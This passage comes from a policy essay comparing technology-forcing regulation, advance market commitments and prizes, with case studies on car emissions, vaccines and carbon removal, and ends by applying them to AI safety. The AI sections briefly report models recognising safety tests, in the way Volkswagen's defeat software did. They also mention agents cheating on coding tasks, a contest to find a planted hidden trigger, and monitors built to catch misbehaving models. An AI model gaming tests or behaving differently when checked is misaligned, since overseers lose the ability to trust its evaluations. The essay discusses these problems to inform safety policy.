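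In the ten-country example, this would narrow the cost gap for a government even if the price of the precaution stayed the same, because some of the money would go to its own voters. There are now many such voters. ECIU counts 36.2 million clean energy jobs worldwide, against 32.1 million in fossil fuels and the manufacture of combustion engines. But the old industries also have workers and owners, as do half-clean ones such as HCFC manufacturing.

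The US Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 gave tax credits for clean electricity, electric cars and the factories that make the equipment. Many of the new factories went to districts that vote Republican, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending energy tax credits. Congress still cut the credits that July, and only two House Republicans voted against the final bill. The law ended the credit for electric car buyers in September and set early deadlines for new wind and solar farms. In January 2026, the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time.

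This counts against any strong version of the theory. Companies and workers with a lot to lose did not save the policy, and their own representatives voted to cut it. A weaker version survives, because Congress kept the credits for large batteries, and many of those for factories, for years longer than the ones for wind and solar, and factories were what the Republican districts had gained. The coalition was also very young, since the law had been in force for less than three years and many of the factories it paid for were not yet running. But Germany's solar subsidies had been building an industry for far longer when European governments began to cut them, and that industry could not prevent the cuts either.

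Low prices have held up better than political support. The Energy Transitions Commission judges that federal action has kept the American shift to clean energy from speeding up but has not stopped it, since a cheap solar farm is still worth building without a tax credit. American emissions so far provide little evidence either way. They rose in 2025, mainly because high gas prices and a cold winter led power companies to burn more coal, and the Global Carbon Project expects them to fall by 1.3 per cent this year as that effect fades.

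The Commission also has doubts about investment elsewhere. Much of the growth in clean energy spending since 2022 came from China, American projects that had the tax credits, and large government-backed projects. It is unclear how much would continue if that support ended.

### What a low price leaves undone

The Energy Transitions Commission groups the world's greenhouse gas emissions, about 60 billion tonnes a year, by the cost of eliminating them. Clean electricity could eliminate around 60 per cent, from power stations, cars, buildings and lighter industry, at little or no extra cost. Another 15 per cent or so comes from heavy industry, aviation and shipping, where clean methods exist but cost much more. Most of the remainder comes from farming, land use and waste, which have no clear technological solution.

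Even the part that is cheap to clean up is going slowly, partly because new solar farms have to compete with existing coal plants. Suppose that electricity from a new coal plant costs $60 per megawatt-hour, half to repay the cost of construction and half for fuel and staff. Solar power with batteries costs $55, so a company building a new plant should choose solar. But the owner of an existing coal plant has already paid for construction and saves only $30 by closing it, so switching makes financial sense only if solar costs less than $30. The world had 2,070 gigawatts of coal plants in 2020 and 2,240 in 2025, while the IEA's path to net zero has 1,240 in 2035. China is still building coal plants at close to a record rate, although they run for fewer hours each year and earn less.

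The same delay applies to cars. About 27 per cent of those sold this year will be electric, but roughly nine in ten on the road still run on a combustion engine alone, and most of them will last for years.

Electricity also has to reach its users, and in China some wind and solar output still goes to waste because the grid cannot use it. Factories can be slow to adopt clean technology even when its cost is competitive. Industrial heat pumps, which supply heat for jobs such as drying and washing, can compete on cost in 17 EU countries but provide less than 1 per cent of the heat they could.

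Tariffs can cancel out the low price of clean technology. China makes 83 per cent of the world's renewable energy equipment, and many governments would rather protect their own manufacturers than buy from it. The United States has charged a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars since 2024. A government may have good reasons for this, such as keeping an industry alive or avoiding dependence on a rival. But depending on a foreign supplier is less dangerous for panels than for fuel, because a country that stops importing panels keeps the ones it has, while one that stops importing gas soon runs out.

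The free-rider problem remains where the clean option costs more. The Commission lists 969 clean projects in heavy industry and aviation worldwide. Only 161 have reached a final investment decision, and 45 per cent of those are in China. Cleaner jet fuel makes up less than 0.7 per cent of the fuel aircraft burn. A steelmaker that pays extra to make clean steel loses sales to one that doesn't, so the European Union, which charges its own producers for their emissions, began charging importers as well in January 2026. Barrett described this kind of border charge in 2008 and expected it to stop production from moving abroad, but not to stop other countries from free riding.

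Shipping has come closest to a global rule. In April 2025 governments approved a carbon price and a fuel standard for ships worldwide. A coalition led by the United States then won a one-year delay in adopting them, after China, Greece and Cyprus changed their votes.

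## Regulation that forces safer technology into existence

A government can control what companies sell on its own territory, even though it cannot impose a fuel standard on the world's ships by itself. Some governments have used that power to demand products that nobody yet knew how to make at a reasonable price, an approach called technology-forcing regulation. The Montreal Protocol's phase-out of CFCs worked partly this way, but the best-known case is the regulation of cars in the United States.

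### How a forcing rule works

The government sets a limit that existing technology cannot meet at acceptable cost, and a date when the limit takes effect. It backs the limit with a penalty, such as a ban on selling products that fail. Companies then invest in research, as do outside suppliers who hope to sell them a solution. As the date approaches, the government reviews their progress and keeps, tightens or postpones the rule.

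The penalty works only if companies expect the government to enforce it. Suppose a cleaner engine would cost a carmaker $200 million to develop, and a year without sales would cost it $1 billion. If the carmaker is sure the government will enforce the rule, it pays for the research. If it thinks the chance of enforcement is one in ten, its expected loss is only $100 million, so it waits. Its estimate also depends on what its rivals do. If they all wait, the government can enforce the rule only by shutting down the entire industry, and few people will expect it to. If one company has a car that passes, customers will still have cars to buy, and the other companies can no longer count on a postponement.

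Officials also have to decide whether a standard is feasible, and the companies that would have to meet it know the most about that. *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (Hart, 2018) compares the process to a negotiation, in which industry gains leverage when costs look high and regulators gain it when benefits look large. Officials will never force any new technology if they believe every warning that a standard can't be met, but ignoring all such warnings may close factories over a limit that nobody can meet.

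### The 90 per cent cut

In 1970 Congress required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) by the 1975 model year, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. It based these targets on health data rather than engineering. At a later Senate hearing, Senator Thomas Eagleton recalled estimates that safe air would require cuts of 92.5 to 99 per cent, depending on the pollutant. Lee Iacocca, then a Ford executive, said the law could do "irreparable damage to the American economy".

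One promising device, the catalytic converter, already existed. It is a canister in the exhaust pipe containing metals such as platinum, on which carbon monoxide and unburned fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a report for the US government, describes how carmakers told California in March 1964 that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 model year. In June the state certified four devices as practical, three of them converters from outside suppliers. In August the carmakers announced that they could meet the rule for 1966 after all, using their own engine adjustments.

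The same argument took place nationally in 1972, when five companies asked the EPA for the one-year delay the law allowed. Engelhard, a catalyst maker, said its converter had met the 1975 limits for 25,000 miles, and later for the full 50,000 the law required. Ford replied that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and special oil and had not followed the official driving cycle. Engelhard's officials also testified that Chrysler had dropped the company as a supplier to punish it for contradicting Chrysler in public, which Chrysler denied. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the delay. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, the agency had to build up its own knowledge because a 1969 legal settlement had barred the carmakers from sharing their emissions research.

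The carmakers sued. In February 1973 a court told Ruckelshaus to reconsider, on the ground that wrongly refusing a delay would do more harm than wrongly granting one. In his second decision, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), he was ready to discount the carmakers' warnings of production breakdowns because they had "an obvious interest in painting a dark picture". But he gave weight to similar warnings from two component makers, who would lose sales if he granted a delay. He concluded that models making up 66 per cent of sales would almost certainly pass the test, but that fitting some ten million new devices in a single year could stop assembly lines.

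Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay but set interim limits. California had about a tenth of national sales, and its limits were strict enough to require converters on every new passenger car there, so the companies had to learn to mass-produce converters. The table gives the main limits in grams per mile.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with no controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
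| Federal limit, 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| Interim federal limit, 1975 | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Interim California limit, 1975 | 0.9 | 9 | 2.0 |
| Original limits for 1975–76 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Volvo with three-way converter, tested in 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| Federal limit for 1982, as Congress set it in 1977 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits. General Motors (GM) told Congress that converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price, because engineers could tune an engine for efficiency and let the converter clean the exhaust. GM had its own reasons to favor converters, since by one estimate it had spent $215 million on them and its 1974 cars used more fuel than those of any other American maker. Honda, meanwhile, had built an engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. With the industry divided,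 Congress kept the interim limits for 1975, and that year GM fitted converters to all its cars.

Nitrogen oxides were harder to control. A three-way converter removes all three pollutants, but only if a sensor and a computer keep the engine's mix of air and fuel very close to 14.5 to 1. In early 1975 a GM vice president called this system "a theoretical possibility". The next year a Volvo equipped with it beat all the original limits in California's tests and used less fuel than Volvos with weaker controls. Critics pointed out that California's test was easier than the EPA's and that the sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. Volvo and Saab were losing American sales because of high Swedish wages and a strong krona, and a cleaner car was a way to compete. Dexter thinks it quite possible that Congress would have weakened the limits without these foreign companies.

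Congress postponed the limits again in 1977. The original hydrocarbon limit took effect in 1980, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit a year or two later. The nitrogen oxide limit rose from 0.4 to 1.0 and did not return to 0.4 until 1994. The carmakers were therefore partly right that the deadlines were too early, but wrong that the limits could not be met. According to Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules* (2026), cars on the road today are 99 per cent cleaner than in 1970.

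### Why airbags took nearly twenty years longer

At almost the same time, another federal agency ordered the same companies to protect front-seat passengers automatically by July 1973, which in practice meant airbags. GM offered them from 1974 to 1976, sold only 10,000 and stopped. Gerard and Lave (2007) compare the two rules in *Experiments in technology forcing*. They argue that airbags were no more complex or expensive than converters, and that the outcomes differed because of how the government carried out its rules. The safety agency could postpone its own deadline, so carmakers had a strong reason to keep asking for delays. The EPA could grant only a one-year delay, and anything longer needed an act of Congress.

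Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, object that this treats the technologies as black boxes and ignores how much carmakers and suppliers had to develop together. GM's sales figures suggest that the two cases also differed in whether buyers had a choice. Buyers did not want to pay for the early airbags, and Chrysler made them standard only in 1988, when safety had begun to sell cars. Buyers had little reason to pay for a converter either, but the law gave them no choice. Companies under the same law also differed in how far they believed it would be enforced. Hudson, in *Regulator credibility*, cites Gerard and Lave's earlier suggestion that Chrysler may have held back on research because it doubted that regulators would enforce the limits.

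### Scrubbers

Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which irritates the lungs and causes acid rain. A scrubber removes it by passing the exhaust gas through a material such as wet limestone. London power stations were using scrubbers by 1926, so the American rules of the 1970s forced companies to make an existing technology cheap and reliable.

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, found that inventors filed no more than four American patents for controlling sulphur dioxide in any year before 1970, and at least 76 in every year afterwards. The number of companies selling scrubbers in the United States rose from one to sixteen during the 1970s. In the longest set of patents, the timing of new and expected laws accounted for 39 per cent of the year-to-year variation, and public research spending for only 4 per cent. The comparison somewhat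 favours the laws, because the researchers chose the years in which they expected inventors to respond.

Publicly funded research helped the EPA's standard survive in court. The agency could base the standard only on technology that was "adequately demonstrated", and power companies sued, arguing that scrubbers were not. The EPA paid for three prototypes at a power station in Kentucky and increased its spending in the mid-1970s to prove that scrubbers worked. The research produced few patents, but Hart credits it with a vital part in bringing costs far below the industry's forecasts.

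The strictest limits covered only new power stations. A 1979 rule made these remove 70 to 90 per cent of their sulphur dioxide, so companies kept their old ones running and bought fewer scrubbers than expected. Companies also earned nothing extra by exceeding the standard. *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2001) compared patents with individual plants' records and found that inventions patented before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur dioxide. From 1995, power companies could sell permits for pollution they avoided, so each extra tonne removed was worth money. Inventions patented in the 1990s lowered running costs and also improved removal. However, Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2004) report that new scrubbers became more efficient as more plants used them, so practical experience may have brought gains that Popp's patent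 data do not capture.

Trading had a drawback for invention, though, because more than half of the 1995 reduction came from switching fuels, mostly to low-sulphur coal. That was a sensible way to cut pollution, but it did nothing to improve scrubbers.

### California's electric cars

In 1990 California required zero-emission cars to make up 2 per cent of large companies' car sales in the state in 1998, 5 per cent in 2001 and 10 per cent in 2003, according to *The California Zero-Emission Vehicle Mandate*. In practice this meant battery cars. *Public policy, industrial innovation, and the zero emission vehicle* recounts a battery expert's testimony at the original hearings that drivers would have to replace an ordinary lead-acid pack every fifteen months for $3,000 to $4,000.

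California officials dropped the early quotas in the state's zero emission vehicle mandate in 1996. In June 2002, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Takes Sharp Turn on Emissions*, a federal judge blocked key parts of what remained while two carmakers pursued a lawsuit. The Public Policy Institute of California (2007) concluded that the programme had done little to make battery cars cheaper or better. Others credit it with starting a revolution in clean cars, as Collantes and Sperling note in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate* (2008), and it probably did draw engineers towards hybrids. But buyers of consumer electronics did more than the mandate to fund the batteries that later made electric cars practical.

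In 1970 a working catalytic converter already existed, and engineers had to make it last 50,000 miles. In 1990 no available battery was close to what electric cars needed, and lithium-ion cells were not yet on sale. How regulators postponed the requirements also mattered. Ruckelshaus delayed the national limit but kept a guaranteed market for converters in California, while California's officials removed the quotas that would have guaranteed sales of the first electric cars.

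### Can a rule pay for itself?

Michael Porter of Harvard Business School argued in the 1990s that well-designed environmental rules can leave companies better off, because strict rules make managers look for savings they overlook out of habit. When regulators required 3M to cut its solvent emissions by 90 per cent, for example, it avoided solvents altogether by switching to water-based coatings. Many economists reply that competitive firms would already have found any large savings.

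Researchers distinguish two versions of Porter's claim. The weak version is that regulation leads to more innovation. The strong version is that this innovation more than covers the cost of complying, so profits or productivity rise.

Most of the evidence supports the weak form of the Porter hypothesis, that regulation prompts some kinds of innovation. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, combined results from 58 papers and found that regulation generally increased green innovation. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, found that American limits on car emissions raised patenting from 1970 to 1998 and made domestic companies more innovative relative to foreign rivals. But companies may have patented more pollution controls while doing less research on other things.

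The strong form has much weaker support. Hart reports that economists have generally not confirmed it, though studies that follow companies for several years often find savings that cover part of the cost. The OECD calls the evidence inconclusive. *Market-based environmental regulation and competitiveness* (Mansouri and Tounsi, 2026) finds that environmental taxes raise productivity and research spending in developed economies but have little effect in developing ones. Porter's own examples are mostly successes, so they are a poor guide to how the average regulation performs.

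Technology forcing can work even when the safer technology does not pay for itself. If it did, companies would have reason to adopt it without a rule once they noticed the savings. An EPA study put the cost of the 90 per cent emissions cut at $746 per car, which few drivers would have paid voluntarily. A forcing rule gives every company the same reason to reduce that cost and stops any of them from gaining by leaving the equipment out.

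### What the successful rules had in common

The limits on car emissions were set in grams per mile, which any laboratory could measure. A measurable standard is not enough by itself, since the airbag rule also had one, based on crash-dummy readings, and companies can cheat. Volkswagen, for example, wrote software that detected emissions tests and cleaned up the exhaust only during them.

The limits also gave outsiders a reason to prove the industry wrong, since Engelhard wanted to sell catalysts and Honda and Volvo wanted to sell cars. A rule like this works best when several suppliers compete to meet it and at least one does not depend on the companies that oppose the rule.

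Regulators had to hold the deadline, or at least make companies give something up for each delay. The rule covered imports as well as American cars, so a company that paid for converters could not lose American customers to a rival selling dirtier cars, whereas a steelmaker that pays for clean steel can lose customers to dirtier producers. Hart adds that companies often build to the standard of the strictest large market rather than leave it.

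### AI rules in 2026

The most important law for the most capable AI models is the European Union's AI Act. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which by default include any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

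The Act protects its market well, since it covers any model sold in the EU, wherever the developer trained it. A developer can still release a model later in Europe than elsewhere, but it gives up a large market while it waits. The penalty is also large enough to influence developers.

The Act sets no numerical limit comparable to grams per mile for car emissions. It requires testing that reflects the state of the art, and the accompanying voluntary code of practice lets each developer define its own levels of risk and justify which ones it accepts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published such frameworks by 2024, before the duties applied. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, also makes the largest developers publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. These laws require little that the most careful developers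 had not already promised, but they do more to hold those companies to their promises and to bring less careful ones up to the same level.

A legal duty tied to the state of the art resembles the scrubber rules more than the car limits. Hart notes that standards based on the best available technology can spread that technology without encouraging anyone to improve on it. Popp adds that companies may even avoid improving if regulators respond by raising the standard. A duty tied to the state of the art encourages regulators to do so.

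A forcing rule for AI would require a result that no current model achieves. For example, it might require that from 2029 skilled attackers get help with a biological weapon in no more than one of 10,000 attempts. Regulators could measure that, but unlike a fixed driving cycle, the test would have to change as attackers improve. Alignment is harder to measure, because the aim is for a system to behave as intended when nobody is checking, and developers have reported that their models sometimes recognise a safety test, as Volkswagen's software did. Setting a deadline is also difficult, because five years was a reasonable lead time for a car engine but covers several generations of AI models.

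The largest difference between car emissions and AI safety may be who can supply the solutions. Engelhard could build a converter, run it on a car and tell the government that it worked, even though Ford disagreed. Nobody outside an AI company can align its private models, because alignment depends on how the company trains them. Filters that block dangerous requests and software that monitors AI agents are more like converters, because outside companies can build and sell them and would gain from a stricter rule. A forcing rule would therefore probably improve filters and monitors before it improved alignment.

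## Prizes and advance purchase commitments

Under a forcing rule, companies risk losing sales if they fail to develop a safer product. A sponsor that cannot impose such a rule can instead promise to pay once the product exists. Governments, charities and groups of companies can all do this.

### Paying for effort and paying for results

Most research funding is what economists call push funding, in which a funder picks a promising project and covers its costs whether or not it succeeds. Pull funding pays only for results. It can be a prize for whoever first solves a problem, or an advance market commitment, which is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, at a set price, if it meets a specification.

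Suppose a vaccine would cost a company 200 million to develop and has a one-in-four chance of working. To break even on average, the company must earn 800 million above production costs if the vaccine works. Patients in poor countries cannot pay that much. But if donors promise to buy 100 million doses at 10 each, and each dose costs 2 to make, the company earns 8 a dose, or 800 million in total.

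The donors pay 1 billion for a success and nothing for a failure. Funding the research themselves would cost them the same on average, since they would need four attempts at 200 million each and then 200 million to make the doses. The advantage of the promise is that companies decide which attempts are worth making, and they know more about their own chances. A funder that cannot tell a project with a one in four chance from one with a one in twenty chance may pay for both. The promise attracts only the better project, because a one in twenty chance of 800 million is worth 40 million, which is less than the 200 million an attempt costs.

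Competition makes the promise more expensive. If two companies each have a one in four chance and would split the order if both succeeded, each can expect only 175 million, which is less than it spends. To attract both, the donors would have to raise the total profit to about 914 million, but the chance of getting a vaccine would rise from 25 to 44 per cent.

The promise must also bind the donors. Once the vaccine exists, the company has already spent its 200 million and would rather sell at 3 a dose than not sell at all. Donors who can still bargain will be tempted to offer 3, and a company that foresees this will not develop the vaccine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

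### The pneumococcal vaccine

The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004, mainly for diseases such as malaria that lacked a vaccine. The first large one had an easier target, pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in 2007 for a vaccine against it (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020, *Advance Market Commitments*). Kremer, Levin and Snyder all helped to design the scheme, so they know it well but are not neutral.

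Gavi, an international organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries, opened the scheme in 2009. Companies competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Gavi expected to need 200 million doses a year. A company that committed to supply a share of them received the same share of the $1.5 billion fund, as a bonus on its first doses. In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each committed to 30 million doses a year, which earned each of them 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines* (Snyder, Begor and Berndt, 2011) describes the bargain as a premium on early doses in exchange for long-term supply at lower prices.

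The donors tied the bonus to capacity because, if they had added it to every dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, though more slowly.

By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries, and by 2018 nearly half of the children in those countries were receiving it, a higher share than worldwide. By 2020 the price had fallen to $2.90, and a third supplier, the Serum Institute of India, had qualified with a vaccine reportedly priced at $2. Lower-income countries in the Americas that bought outside the scheme were paying $12 or more. Kremer and his co-authors estimate that the vaccine saved 700,000 lives.

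It is much less clear how many of those lives the commitment itself saved. In 2007 a vaccine for the strains common in rich countries was already on sale, and vaccines for the strains common in poor countries were in late trials, so the promise came too late to prompt most of the research. Kremer and colleagues call this a technologically close target, where the main task is getting companies to build enough factories. They concede that they "lack a valid counterfactual", since nobody knows when the vaccines would have arrived without the promise, or at what price.

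Their best evidence is a comparison with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi bought that vaccine over a similar period without an advance commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, and shortages were milder. If the pneumococcal vaccine had spread as slowly as the rotavirus one, 67 million fewer infants would have received it. This is reasonable evidence that the commitment expanded supply, although it relies on a single comparison, and two vaccines can spread at different speeds for many reasons. There is hardly any evidence that the commitment sped up invention. The Serum Institute's vaccine is the most likely example, but its development also received substantial push funding.

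The economists argue that the scheme was still worth the money. At the original prices, the vaccine cost about $83 per year of healthy life saved, which is so cheap that even a small chance that the scheme sped up its use would justify the commitment.

### Carbon removal

Frontier, a fund that Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched in 2022, followed the model of the vaccine scheme but applied it to a much less developed technology. It pays companies to remove carbon dioxide from the air and store it permanently, which only a dozen or so were attempting when the fund started. Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026) reports that the total commitment has risen to $1.8 billion and that the AI company Anthropic has joined the buyers.

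The table shows some of the contracts in Frontier's *Writing*, the fund's list of announcements, with the price per tonne calculated from each. The last column gives the range of costs Frontier expects if a method grows to a very large scale.

| Date | Supplier and method | Tonnes | Price per tonne | Expected cost at large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Charm Industrial, storing carbon from plant matter | 112,000 | $473 | $60–200 |
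| November 2023 | Heirloom, direct capture from air | 26,900 | $989 | $200–300 |
| November 2023 | CarbonCapture, direct capture from air | 45,500 | $440 | $200–300 |
| December 2023 | Lithos Carbon, crushed rock on fields | 154,240 | $370 | $75–200 |
| December 2024 | Terradot, crushed rock on fields | 90,000 | $300 | $75–200 |
| February 2025 | Phlair, direct capture from air | 47,000 | $651 | $200–300 |
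| October 2026 | 44.01, turning the gas into rock underground | 20,932 | $559 | not given |

Prices have not clearly fallen. By October 2026, according to Frontier's *Progress*, the fund had contracted $679 million for about 1.84 million tonnes, or $370 a tonne. Contracts added since November 2025 average $415, compared with $363 for the earlier ones. This is partly because Frontier keeps buying removal by new methods, which are expensive at first, so the average can rise even if each method is getting cheaper. Suppliers have delivered 91,837 tonnes, 5 per cent of the amount contracted. The fund has helped to create an industry of hundreds of companies, but it is too early to say whether it has made carbon removal cheap.

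Carbon removal also lacks a natural customer. Poor countries wanted the pneumococcal vaccine and could keep buying it at $2 or $3, but nobody gains much privately from having a tonne of carbon dioxide removed from the air. Frontier expects the market to need hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2050, mostly through government policy, and it now favours projects in places where governments are likely to take over the payments.

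Until then the industry depends on a few buyers. Microsoft has made 75 per cent of all engineered carbon removal purchases, according to *科技巨頭押寶碳移除 Frontier聯盟加碼注資* (2026) by CNA, Taiwan's national news agency. This year Microsoft told some suppliers that it would pause purchases because it may already have bought enough to meet its target. The European Union is trying to bring in more buyers. On 2 December, the European Commission's *Commission mobilises first coalition of corporate buyers to invest over €120 million* (2026) announced the first signed and planned purchases from 13 European projects.

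### The Netflix Prize

A prize suits a problem whose solution the sponsor needs only once. In 2006 Netflix, then a postal DVD rental company, offered $1 million for a program that predicted its customers' film ratings 10 per cent more accurately than its own program did. Netflix measured accuracy on ratings it had kept secret, so entrants could not tune their programs to the answers. Three teams merged and won in 2009.

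Competitors for a prize often hide their progress from one another and duplicate work. Netflix dealt with this well by paying $50,000 a year to the leading team on condition that it publish its method, so that everyone else could build on it. The winning program met the specification, but Netflix never put all of it into service. The last gains in accuracy were not worth the engineering they required, and customers were by then moving from DVDs to streaming, where the company could see what they watched.

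Sponsors usually get a winner. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) lists 18 prizes. Sponsors awarded 12 of them, after a median of three years, and left two unawarded. The other four were still running or had been partly paid out. But the list covers well-known prizes, so it probably leaves out many that failed with little notice.

### Writing a promise that works

A specification can be too loose as well as too narrow. XPRIZE, a foundation that runs large technology contests, changed the rules of one contest partway through, and many competitors dropped out. It awarded no grand prize, because the several entrants that met the objective criteria failed the judges' subjective assessment. *Pulling on ai safety with money*, an essay that recommends large prizes for AI safety, cites this as a warning to sponsors. Frontier reduces the risk by naming, for each method, the measurement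 rules a supplier must follow. Its *approved issuers and protocols for offtake* gives the exact version of each rule and the date from which it applies, so Frontier can improve the specification between contracts without changing it for suppliers that have already signed. Companies also have a strong interest in specifications that fit their own product and exclude a rival's, and Kremer and colleagues warn sponsors to expect lobbying.

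The sponsor has to set a price before anyone knows the cost. Overpaying wastes some money, but underpaying may mean that no product appears, which is much worse for a vaccine. Kremer and his co-authors calculate that, under one set of assumptions, $3.50 a dose was a better offer than $2 if there was even a 4 per cent risk that companies would refuse the lower price. They also think that at least one of the two companies would probably have accepted less. A contract can allow for falling costs. For example, Industry and Energy reports that Frontier's price for Charm Industrial drops by at least 37 per cent between 2024 and 2030, and could fall by 75 per cent.

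Long contracts protect suppliers from a sponsor that later wants to pay less, but they cover only the amounts they specify. Microsoft's suppliers learned that they could not rely on a large customer without a binding commitment. A sponsor that may go bankrupt or lose interest should therefore hand the money to a trustee at the start.

The vaccine scheme required each country to pay part of the price, so that the sponsor would not pay for a product that passed its test but failed in use. A vaccine that met the technical standard would have earned its maker little if no country wanted it. The economists consider this market test most valuable for distant targets, where the sponsor knows least about what the product will be like.

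### Proposals for AI safety

Most funding for AI safety research still pays for effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million in total funding, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It pays researchers monthly, after they report on agreed milestones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the largest AI companies, has made two rounds of grants for independent research through its *AI Safety Fund*.

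Outcome-based funding exists on a smaller scale. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026), who manages a fund for research on corrigibility (making AI systems accept correction), reports awarding $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September for completed work, and hopes to award more than $60,000 in December. Harms chose the winners alone. The prizes are not yet regular and large enough for researchers to plan around, but Harms wants them to be.

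The largest prize on offer rewards AI companies for helping to check one another's safety before they deploy a model. 杨 (2026), in *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金*, reports that a non-profit called SFC is offering between $5 million and $20 million for this. An independent auditor would lead each inspection and hire a rival company as a contractor. The investor Jaan Tallinn has promised at least $5 million, plus $1 for every $2 from other donors, up to a further $5 million.

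*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggests rewards of millions or billions of dollars for major breakthroughs, for example in understanding how models work internally. Delaney's essay *AI safety prizes* (July 2026) considers a grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, for solving alignment. But Delaney doubts that anyone can write a detailed technical specification for it and prefers rewards for smaller steps.

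### What a sponsor could specify now

A sponsor could specify which failure a method must reduce, by how much, and how much performance may be lost. For example, it could offer $100 million for a training method that cuts the rate at which AI agents cheat on coding tasks from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent, while lowering their score on ordinary tasks by no more than one point out of 100. Independent judges would apply the method to several models, including one the entrants had never seen, and test those models on secret tasks.

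The test would need to be large. With 1,000 tasks, a winning method may fail on at most five. A method that fails 1 per cent of the time, twice the limit, would still pass by luck about once in fifteen tries. If ten teams entered such methods, there would be an even chance that at least one passed. With 10,000 tasks, such a method would almost never pass. A big prize attracts many entrants, so it needs a stricter test than a small one.

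Delaney's essay mentions one such contest, in which the trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger that Jane Street had planted in a model. It also suggests a contest for monitors, in which entrants use a weak model to catch a stronger one that researchers have trained to misbehave. The rules would set a minimum reliability and a maximum computing budget. Monitors suit a contest because the judges know which actions were malicious. But a monitor that catches models trained to misbehave may miss one whose bad behaviour nobody planned.

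One objection is that prizes are easiest to write for the problems that need them least. A reader of *Pulling on ai safety with money* commented that many alignment problems have no reliable measure, and that AI systems doing research can perhaps already work through the ones that do. The essay's author replied that AI systems are best at problems where they can see steady improvement, while prizes are for problems with a clear goal but no known route to it. Finding a hidden trigger is that kind of problem, but gradually reducing a cheating rate is not, so the objection applies more strongly to my training method example than to the trigger contest.

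### What a sponsor could not specify

Alignment as a whole has no such test, since it includes how a system behaves when nobody is checking. Mathematical proofs are easy to verify, and *Pulling on ai safety with money* suggests paying for proofs that a model has particular properties. But a proof establishes only its formal statement, and nobody has written a formal statement of "does what its users intend" for a system that can write software or run a business.

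Delaney suggests letting a panel of experts decide instead, and paying only if researchers of differing views agree that the problem is solved. This avoids the need for a specification that no one can write, but researchers can't predict what the panel will accept. If they expect the panel to recognise a correct solution only one time in ten, a $1 billion prize is worth $100 million to someone who already has the solution, and much less to someone who has yet to look for it.

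Delayed payment would help a little. *Proposal for an AI Safety Prize* suggests that several companies fund a prize together, with a second award for any idea that still worked in a far more capable system within four years. As in the vaccine scheme's market test, part of the money would depend on how the method performs in use. But few small research groups can wait four years for their money. Sponsors also need to act quickly. Six years passed between the proposal for advance market commitments and the first vaccine contracts, and the models described in a specification would be out of date after a delay that long.

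### Who would buy a method

Once an inventor publishes a training method, any developer can use it without paying, whereas a supplier can sell vaccine doses to one country at a time. Developers have little reason to buy a method they will soon get free, so the buyer has to be someone who wants every developer to have it, such as a government, a philanthropist or a group of companies. The sponsor pays once, on the condition that the inventor publishes the method, as Netflix required for its yearly prizes.

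Companies that fund a prize together face the free-rider problem again. In *Proposal for an AI Safety Prize*, the example is five companies contributing $2 million each, while a sixth gets the published method for free. At that price the five might pay anyway for the good publicity, but they probably wouldn't for a prize of billions. Frontier companies may also be best placed to win, but could prefer to keep a useful method secret. Delaney suggests limiting some prizes to researchers outside these companies, who would care more about the cash.

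Some safety products do come in units. Delaney's most promising candidate is hardware for checking how a data centre uses its chips. A sponsor could promise to buy a set number of devices that let a data centre run existing models but not train new ones. Like a vaccine, such a device has a price, a specification and a production cost, and a rival cannot obtain one just by reading a paper. The likely buyer is a government that wants to verify an agreement.

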